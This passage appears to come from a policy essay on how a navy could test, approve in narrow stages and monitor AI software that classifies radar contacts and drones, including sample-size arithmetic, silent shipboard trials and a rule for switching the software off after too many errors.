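This much testing could delay a system that would save sailors' lives. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from the autonomous systems it uses in Ukraine. CSIS wants American forces to experiment with such systems in their own exercises now, and to study where the systems fail as they gain more autonomy.

Testing can compare a tool's performance with the crew's. Suppose a crew fails to recognise 10% of attack drones in time, and a new tool misses ten out of 200 in realistic trials. The 95% upper bound on the tool's miss rate is about 8.5%, so it is probably an improvement. Two hundred trials can therefore justify using it against drones, whereas proving that it almost never fails would take tens of thousands. The comparison also has to include false alarms, because a tool that called everything a drone would never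 miss one.

A navy can also test the software in a silent trial, in which it runs on board but the watch team cannot see its answers. Analysts later compare those answers with what each contact turned out to be. If ten ships each confirm the identity of 50 contacts a day, they will have 30,000 confirmed contacts in two months, enough to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. However, if one contact in 1,000 is hostile, the trial will include only 30 hostile ones, and even if the software recognised all 30, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. In peacetime the number of hostile contacts would be close to zero, so the navy would also need exercises in which its own boats play the attackers and try to deceive the software.

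After a silent trial, the navy could approve one narrow use, such as choosing where to point a camera in open water by day. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which their forces may use a system. Narrow approval also means the trials have to cover fewer conditions. If the classifier does well, the navy could let it label contacts on the main display, and much later let it recommend a response. Each step needs new trials because the consequences of an error become more serious, from losing a few seconds when the camera points the wrong way to possibly shooting down an airliner on a wrong recommendation.

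Under wartime pressure, officers will tend to use software outside the conditions it was approved for. An officer with 40 contacts to identify and a classifier that works well in open water will be tempted to leave it on in harbour. Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing. Software that only gives advice needs a similar rule, and the display could help by marking any label the software produces outside its approved conditions.

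Monitoring in service can show when approval should end. Suppose the navy accepted a failure rate of 1%, and a ship checks 200 labels a week. The ship would expect about two errors a week. Six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks, so the navy could decide in advance to switch the software off and investigate if a ship finds at least six errors in a week. Chance alone would trigger this rule a little less than once a year, which is tolerable. The rule would catch a bad update or a change in local traffic, but probably not an enemy who causes one false label on the day of an attack.

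Switching the software off also has to be practical. The ship needs a copy of the previous version, and a watch team that can still do the work by hand, as Babick recommends. Otherwise a captain who sees six errors in a week may keep the software running because the crew can no longer manage without it.
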